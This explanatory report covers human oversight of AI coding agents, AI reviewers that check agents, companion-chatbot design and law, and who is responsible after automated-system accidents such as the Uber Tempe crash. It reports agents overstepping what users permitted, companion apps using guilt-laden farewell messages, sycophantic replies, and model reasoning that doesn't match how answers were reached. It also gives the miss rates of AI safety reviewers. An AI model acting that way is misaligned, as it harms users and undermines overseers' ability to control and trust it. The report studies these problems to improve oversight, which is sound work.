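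A supervisor watching an agent can catch problems that develop slowly, such as the agent spending ten minutes on the wrong task. But a deletion can take less than a second, so it's too late to interrupt by the time the supervisor notices. The agent or the software around it has to pause before taking such actions. Agents already pause on their own in some cases. On the most difficult tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

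How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues measured this on a five-point scale, after people in a pilot found Feng and colleagues' five user roles difficult to interpret. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained about 2%. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. A hospital that leaves agents' permissions to individual habit may therefore supervise them least closely where mistakes do the most damage.

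### AI systems that check the agent

Some companies now have an AI system review an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such design. The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without review, because the user can restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person to step in.

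The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At 240 requests an hour, a supervisor who checked every flagged action herself would face about 20 false alarms with the filter alone, or 20 minutes of work, and about one with both stages. The slower check would save her about 19 minutes an hour, but she would lose the chance to catch roughly one more overreaching action in ten. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly lie anywhere between 10% and 30%.

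In the experiment with paid testers, the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. People rejected only six of the 116 that it allowed. They would have rejected about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI reviewer's, so the two apparently tended to miss the same commands. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped to only 89.6%.

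Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is easier to do well without the other approval prompts.

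Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar reviewer in the coding tool Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. They don't report what share of dangerous actions it misses, so these figures can't show how well it works.

Somebody also has to check the AI reviewer. Planting dangerous requests in a test environment works for checking both AI and human reviewers. Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

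### Saying what an agent may do

Agents have taken routine instructions as permission to do more than their users intended. AI reviewers can also misjudge what a user has permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

An instruction should include limits as well as a goal. "Clear out the old test data" leaves open which data the developer means and whether the agent may delete it permanently. "Delete the test records from before June in the practice database, and ask before you touch anything else" settles both. Few people will write this carefully every time, so it also matters how the system treats what they leave out. Anthropic's reviewer treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A strict default produces more questions and takes up more of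 the user's attention, so it is most worthwhile for irreversible actions.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. They recommend that tools distinguish what an agent can technically do from what the user intended. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, since a developer who refuses one deletion may want the agent to delete nothing. And they advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from the approvals of Anthropic's testers, for example, would have wrongly treated dangerous commands as acceptable to users.

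Rules written in advance don't fully solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules people wrote themselves stopped less overreach than having a person approve each action or having an AI model review it. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

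Mitchell and colleagues see approval fatigue as part of a larger problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents need people to supervise them while they run.
2. Good supervision takes attention, an up-to-date grasp of what the agent is doing, and skill at the task.
3. Working with agents, as companies now design them, wears down all of these.
4. Developers may then train agents on the approvals of worn-down people, which would favour output that is easy to approve.
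5. Developers and deployers should therefore give overseers' mental needs the same priority as agents' capabilities.

The strength of the evidence for the third step varies. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that attention fades within a session. Evidence that people lose their understanding of the work is mostly self-reported. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 12 of the 21 users in the *Hedwig* survey worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Evidence of lasting skill loss, such as the colonoscopy study described earlier, is more limited. The difference matters because a supervisor who has lost her skill needs practice, not just the break that would help a tired one.

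The fourth step is what Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it in a product. Suppose a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without reading it carefully. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident, skimmable plans, and the next user will read them even less carefully. The loop depends on developers measuring quality by approvals without checking them against anything else, such as how many planted errors the same users catch.

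Their remedies fall into six groups.

| Group | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation | It takes time, and earlier experiments with such steps had mixed results |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together | Some of the changes may already be irreversible |
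| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants errors, or tracks whether reviews get shorter as tasks get harder | It is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may work to the measure |
| Training and exercises | The user regularly does the task without AI | She produces less in the meantime |
| Workload and scheduling | Supervisors take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks | The employer needs more staff |
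| Role design | The overseer doesn't benefit when the agent's work gets approved | A developer supervising her own agent nearly always benefits |

These remedies also have to fit into the attention budget. A question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" might take 20 seconds to answer. Asking it about the riskiest 24 requests each hour would add eight minutes of work, while asking it about all 240 would add 80 minutes.

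Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. They partly accept another possible objection, that better explanations and logs will be enough, but point out that no interface can fully make up for long sessions or a poor match between a supervisor's skills and the system.

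They also reject the idea that human oversight will become obsolete once AI systems reliably do what people want. They say that nobody has shown systems will become this reliable, and that training on users' preferences won't achieve it if users prefer systems that reduce their scepticism.

The results for AI reviewers pose a more immediate challenge to the argument. If software stops 89% of dangerous commands and people stop 14%, its first step holds for some kinds of supervision but not for approving every command. People still have to decide what agents may do and which risks are acceptable, and test whether the reviewer works. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since their remedies include automated checks.

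### Interruptibility, legibility and human oversight

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Three of them concern what people can stop, understand and decide. Bengio and colleagues comment on how mature each principle is but don't assign grades.

| Principle | What it requires | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent can't tamper with the controls | Governance frameworks agree on the need, but the technical methods are still evolving |
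| Legibility | People can understand the agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps | "Among the most well-established requirements" in AI governance, though conventional explanation methods have limits with agents |
| Human oversight | People make decisions at defined points, chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity | "Actively developing", with approval of each action "already showing strain" |

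To allow interruption, the stop control has to run outside the agent, in the system that hosts it. Newer designs offer several responses, such as slowing, pausing or shutting down the agent, or cutting off its access to a sensitive resource. Stopping the agent is often not enough, because halting it halfway through an update to the worklist program could leave the program unusable. Bengio and colleagues therefore include undo mechanisms, such as grouping actions into chunks that people can reverse together. They assign responsibility for reversing the agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the hospital, a cloud company or both.

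Legibility goes further than logging because people must be able to understand an agent's actions as well as reconstruct them. Agreement on this goal is further along than the methods for achieving it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning didn't always match how it reached its answer, so a readable explanation may still be wrong. They also describe a commitment by Chinese developers to flag critical operations to users as they happen, which helps people who can't follow every step.

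The difficulty in human oversight is deciding when an agent should ask for approval. Singapore's government framework requires approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. These arrangements let the supervisor concentrate on fewer decisions.

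Bengio and colleagues also support graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs less approval as it proves reliable. This gives the hospital a reason to keep good records, but a long list of approvals is poor evidence of reliability if the person giving them had stopped reading the requests. Before it relaxes the rules, the hospital should check what the agent actually did and plant errors to estimate how many bad requests its staff would have stopped.

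## Chatbots and companions designed to seem human

Unlike people who check a scan or can stop an agent, users of companion chatbots aren't supervising the system, and they are the ones hurt if a conversation goes badly. The design question is therefore how the chatbot affects them, including how long they keep talking, what they come to believe and whether they still call their friends. The Singapore Consensus called for trials of such effects on users' mental health, and by 2025 researchers had begun to run some.

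### Human-like, sycophantic and manipulative design

Human-like design gives software features that people associate with a person. The simplest are a name and a voice. A chatbot may also remember a user's job interview and bring it up a week later, or express feeling in messages such as "I was worried about you". The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the state law known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot partly as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

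Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a separate issue from human-like design. A chatbot with no name and a flat tone can still assure a user that she was right to shout at her brother.

Manipulative design steers people by weakening their ability to choose, whereas persuasion gives them reasons they can examine. A rough test is whether a message would still work if the user knew how and why the company had chosen it. "You have an early start tomorrow" passes because an early start is a good reason to go to bed, no matter who mentions it.

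Suppose a user tells her AI companion that she is going to bed. If it replies "Please don't go, I'll be alone all night", that is manipulation, because it invents a need and makes her feel guilty about it. "I'll miss you" is harder to classify. A user who chose a role-playing companion may read it as fiction. But if the company tested ten farewells and kept the one that delayed people longest, the line is a tactic to keep her in the conversation, and she would probably resent it if she knew.

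A chatbot's plea to stay can be justified. Suppose a user has just written that she intends to hurt herself, and the chatbot asks her to stay until she has reached a crisis line. This message also appeals to her feelings and delays her departure, but she would probably approve of it later, and it has a clear end point. A rule against all pleas to stay would ban some that might save a life.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps that found manipulative farewell messages in five of them. The messages used guilt, the fear of missing out or descriptions of physically holding the user back, and they significantly increased engagement when researchers tested them on a general sample of people.

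### Experiments on sycophancy and dependence

The clearest experimental effects concern sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom imagined being in a conflict while others discussed one of their own real conflicts with a chatbot. On seven-point scales, sycophantic replies raised people's confidence that they were in the right by about two points for imagined conflicts and one point for real ones, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4 and 0.5 points, respectively.

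People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were more inclined to return. The experiment with imagined conflicts also varied how human the replies sounded. A human-like tone slightly raised people's moral trust in the chatbot but had no significant effect on how right they felt or whether they would return. Sycophancy seems to have mattered much more than tone. The experiments measured intentions right after the exchange, so they can't show how many people later avoided an apology they would otherwise have made.

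The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

People who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than people who used text, after adjustment for how long they talked. This is the opposite of what would be expected if human-like design increased dependence, but the difference is tiny. The adjusted comparison also leaves out any harm done by the extra time people spent with the engaging voice, which they used for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

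In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used a chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even allowing for their scores at the start. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so some people may have used the chatbot more and seen their friends less because they were having a bad month. Average loneliness fell slightly over the trial, but everyone had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether the chatbot caused the fall.

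*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison group. For three weeks, 183 people either chatted daily with Replika, a popular companion app, or played word games. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. When the researchers followed up four weeks later, they found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

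Neither trial supports the idea that companions are addictive for most adults. But the trials were short, and people took part because researchers asked them to. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper to Fang and colleagues' trial, notes that each participant received $100 for completing it. Most of them had never used a companion app. The results are therefore weak evidence about teenagers who seek one out. They are also weak evidence about rare, serious harm, because if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would most likely contain no such case.

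Studies of committed users have found more mixed results. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes one group as "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness but also more problematic use. Other Replika users felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended their companion. These studies had no control groups, so they can't show whether the companion caused either the comfort or the dependence.

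### Lawsuits and single cases

Lawmakers have responded mostly to individual tragedies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI. When the California Senate announced a law in his name, it said he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* also mentions internal Meta documents that reportedly showed the company's chatbot having "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children.

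A single case can reveal a failure that an average would not show, and a record of the conversation can show exactly what the chatbot produced. Neither establishes how often such failures happen, how many people a chatbot has talked out of suicide, or what would have happened without it. A lawsuit also presents only one side's account. Still, a company doesn't need to know the rate before it stops its product from giving a child advice on suicide, because nobody loses anything of value if that advice is blocked. Limits on ordinary companionship need better evidence because they have real drawbacks.

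### What the rules require

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York already had a companion law, but California's was the first with protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California added Adam's Law in September 2026; CalMatters (2026) publishes the text. China's measures on human-like interaction services began to apply in July; Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets them out article by article. The duty to disclose AI interaction in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act followed in August.

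| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | China's measures | EU disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 for most duties | 15 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure that it is AI | When a reasonable person would be misled, and always to known minors | To children, repeated in long conversations | To all users, with pop-ups for those who seem dependent | To everyone by the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
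| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Default limits for children of one hour a session and two hours a day | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | None |
| Crisis | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, plus an alert to a linked parent or a direct route to a helpline | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | None |
| Other protection of minors | Measures against sexual images and suggestions | No memory or push notifications by default, and limits on what the chatbot may express | No virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent under 14 for other companions | Notices that children can understand |

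Adam's Law goes furthest in regulating what chatbots say. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human or has feelings, expressing romantic interest, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks. They must also stop it from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is less strict than this, since a company may instead respond to a credible and imminent threat by giving the child a direct route to a crisis helpline.

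Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors and does not delay the deletion. New Californian laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so SB 243's three-hour reminders could lapse six months before their replacement begins.

China's measures cover adults more fully. They prohibit excessive catering to users, which amounts to a ban on some sycophancy, and emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. They also address the farewell messages directly: when a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct her by continuing the conversation. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), while Californian prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

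The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they are capable of, so a general assistant that can sustain a relationship may count as one. China's measures apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't. The difference matters because Raine was using a general-purpose chatbot. A user can start by asking a chatbot for help with homework and end up confiding in it every night, which shifts their use of the same product from question answering towards companionship.

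The EU duty is broader, covering nearly any AI system that people interact with directly, from customer service to companions, but it concerns only whether they know they are dealing with AI. In its guidelines on the duty, the European Commission (2026) accepts a single prominent notice in most cases, but considers repeated reminders likely to be necessary where users may become attached or distressed, including with companions. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a vague label such as "assistant". The exception for obvious cases applies only where "almost no doubt" remains, and a lifelike robotic pet doesn't qualify. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding, though the Commission intends them to shape enforcement.

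### Protection and adult choice

Few people argue that children should be free to have chatbots as romantic partners, and OpenAI supported Adam's Law. The harder dispute concerns adults. Even the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026), an analysis for Californian legislators, accepts that companions can offer support and comfort. An adult who feels less lonely after an hour with a companion may reasonably ask why the state should interfere, especially if word games are harder to give up than chatbots.

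The best reply is that she chose a companion but not the farewell that keeps her up, and she can't see how the company selected it. The brother she shouted at never chose the chatbot. Competition may not help, because people in the sycophancy experiments preferred the replies that made them less willing to mend a quarrel, so a company that removed the flattery could lose customers.

Restrictions on companion chatbots can increase or reduce users' freedom. A ban on obstructing users who try to leave gives them more control, as does a requirement to answer honestly when they ask whether they are talking to a machine. A compulsory two-hour limit for adults would take a decision away from them. A ban on flattery would have mixed effects, since a user might want an admiring companion in a game but an honest one when asking about their marriage. A setting that users can change would suit that case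 better than a ban.

Rules that protect children also affect adults. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine users' ages, starting with information from the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone most of the children's protections. If a company changes a companion's personality overnight to comply with a new rule, some users may grieve, as the Replika users did. A gradual change with notice would be kinder, except where the old behaviour is dangerous.

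Age is a crude guide to who needs protection. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that China's measures identify vulnerable groups by too simple a standard, and proposes taking users' mental condition into account. A bereaved 40-year-old may well be at greater risk than a cheerful 17-year-old. But to assess users' mental condition, a company would have to infer it from their private conversations, which many adults would find more intrusive than a time limit.

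### Do reminders work?

Lawmakers expect a lot from disclosure. The European Commission says it is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and adjust their trust. The California Legislature (2025) presented SB 243, which makes disclosure one of its main requirements, as a response to "emotional manipulation risks".

A notice that a chatbot is a machine should help people who don't know this, such as someone who thinks a human adviser is recommending a loan, or a child who isn't sure whether her online friend exists. But a person who has downloaded a companion app usually knows what it is. One study of Replika users, summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors*, describes the chatbot as "too human and not human enough", which suggests that people can become attached to a chatbot while well aware that it isn't human. Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine may also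 fail to protect them from flattery if, as the sycophancy results suggest, flattery affects them about as much when the chatbot sounds like a machine.

The timing of reminders is another weakness. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a reminder every three hours would hardly ever have appeared. They cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companions as with chatbots like ChatGPT, but even four times 28 minutes is less than two hours. A child who talks for an hour before school, another after school and another in bed might also never see a reminder that depends on continuous use. Adam's Law would limit her total daily use, which is harder to avoid by taking breaks, though she could switch to another company's chatbot.

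More frequent reminders would reach more people, but users would learn to ignore them, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". The coding testers who approved dangerous commands after dozens of prompts had a similar problem. A late-night notice that nobody is there could conceivably make matters worse for someone in distress. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to pair the notice with a way to reach a person.

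A company could test the effects of these notices by randomly assigning consenting adults to a notice at the start only, a notice every half hour, or a half-hourly notice that also suggests contacting a friend. It would then compare the groups' dependence on the chatbot, time on the app and contact with other people over several months. From 2028, Adam's Law requires companies to check every two years that children and parents can find and use the safety features. Those checks won't show whether children who have read the notice are less dependent on the chatbot.

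## Who answers when a person was in the loop

When a companion chatbot harms a user, attention turns to the company because nobody approved the message in advance. But if CT software flags a bleed and the patient is sent home anyway, most people will look first at the radiologist who signed the report. Whether they should depends on what they mean by "responsible": that she caused the harm, deserves blame for it, is legally liable for it, or has to explain it and put it right.

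Suppose an update to the software triples the false flags from one model of scanner. A hospital manager hears about this from staff but leaves the alert threshold alone for a month, because changing it means paperwork. One night a radiologist dismisses 40 false flags and one correct one, and the patient whose scan was correctly flagged suffers brain damage.

| Notion | What it asks | Where it falls here |
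|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whose act led to it? | Most directly the radiologist, whose click sent the patient home |
| Being to blame | Who behaved worse than they should have, with a fair chance to do better? | Mainly the manager, who knew and waited |
| Being legally liable | Whom can a court order to pay, or punish? | The hospital, since employers in many countries pay for their staff's negligence |
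| Having to explain and correct | Who must find out what went wrong and stop it happening again? | The company, which alone can show what the update changed and reverse it |

A manager appointed the next day would also have to explain the failure, though she had no part in it. A court can divide damages into shares that total 100%, but blame isn't a fixed sum, so a careless radiologist is no less to blame because the previous manager was also negligent.

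A person in the loop is always one of the causes of what a system does, because nothing happens until she approves it. Faas and colleagues adopt a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that calls her contribution to the decision "constitutive". It calls the contribution of a person on the loop "corrective", because she can only change what the system would otherwise do. After an accident, the person in the loop is therefore easy to identify as a cause, even if she could have done little to prevent it.

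### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to cases in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame despite having had limited control over its behaviour, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, which caused a stall, while another pushed it down, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the nose was very high, because the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and came back each time a pilot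 correctly lowered the nose.

French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training and responses among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Elish also finds the pattern in aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if she then fails, she alone is formally at fault.

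Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly, while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and that by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, public accident with an operator visibly at the controls.

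The idea of a crumple zone concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, though Elish thinks those perceptions can influence liability. The term is easy to overuse, because an operator with limited control may still have used that control badly. Calling an operator a crumple zone requires evidence about how much the operator could have done and whether people with more control escaped blame.

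### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed it not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, even to reduce the impact, and relied on the operator to intervene.

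Vasquez was looking down until about one second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Cabin video showed that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she had put her phone, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later gave a different account, saying that she was looking at Uber's messaging app on a work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

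The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Marc Green's *Death By Uber Part 2* criticises a similar finding by the Tempe police, partly because they applied ordinary drivers' reaction times to someone supervising a self-driving car. That objection has some merit if she had only about two seconds, since drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. But an operator with her eyes on the road and her hands hovering over the wheel, as Uber required, should have been quicker. Vasquez probably had a real chance to prevent the death, but she might still have failed.

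Uber had more control than Vasquez did over how dangerous a moment's inattention would be. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from its cars, which let it put more of them on the road. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had a camera facing each operator but seldom checked the video. Its checks over 11 months had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

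The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Vanian (2018) reports in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* that Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, and that the family's lawyer did not reveal the terms. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case. In a letter that gives no reasons, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

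Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article on the case, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

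Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She neglected a task she could have done and broke a rule Uber had taught her. But the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber was relying on a safeguard with a well-known weakness. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Soon after the crash, the local police chief had said Uber would probably not be at fault.

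Explaining the crash and correcting its causes went better. The NTSB assigns no fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. By the time Uber resumed testing, at low speed in Pittsburgh, it had brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's braking active and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

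### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, which the criminal case against Vasquez could not do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

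In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of the losses, which the jury put at about $129 million. McGee, whom the jury held mainly responsible, had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

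Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, but she refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had complained, among other things, that jurors heard public claims about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) defends the judge's rejection of that complaint on the grounds that Tesla had used such claims to sell the feature. Those claims matter to interaction design because drivers form their idea of what a system can do from advertising as well as from the dashboard.

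Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million.

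Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Only the second reason addresses the purpose of punitive damages. A company could bear a third of the fault for a crash whether it made an honest mistake or acted with contempt for its customers' safety. The Chamber of Commerce raises a harder problem for designers when it objects to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry, which would leave manufacturers unsure what is enough. But if common practice were always a defence, a whole industry could escape liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

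The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was obviously at fault. If it stands on appeal, manufacturers will have a stronger financial reason to design for drivers who stop paying attention.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

A crumple zone puts too much blame on one person. Some philosophers worry about the opposite problem, in which nobody is responsible at all. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, gave the best-known version of the argument, which in outline runs:

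1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A system that learns can behave in ways that its developers could not predict and its users could not control.
3. So when such behaviour does harm, there may be nobody who both controlled and foresaw it.
4. In those cases, nobody is responsible.

The weak point is the assumption that foreseeing a harm means predicting the particular case. The company behind the CT tool can't predict which bleeds the software will miss, but it knows the software will miss about 5% of them. A person can be to blame for running a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as a drunk driver is. Uber did not foresee the particular death in Tempe, but the type of accident was foreseeable, because its operators routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and the company trained them for it. Yet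 its software did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk until Uber changed it after the crash.

Another reply is that responsibility may be spread out rather than missing. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 named four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for computer failures: many people contribute to a system, people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Someone may still be responsible even when these obstacles make that person harder to identify.

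The argument is most convincing when everyone took reasonable care. A well-tested tool might miss a bleed of a kind no one had seen before, and an attentive radiologist might miss it too. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, as with many ordinary accidents. The patient can still receive compensation if the law makes the manufacturer or an insurer pay regardless of blame, and the hospital can still have a duty to investigate and explain what happened.

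### What is the person there to do?

The law can create confusion about responsibility by requiring a person in the loop without saying why. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine jobs that such a person may have. The right-hand column below adds what each job might require of a hospital.

| Job | Purpose | What it might require |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias | Time and independent information |
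| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Practice and a working stop control |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Access to the real reasons |
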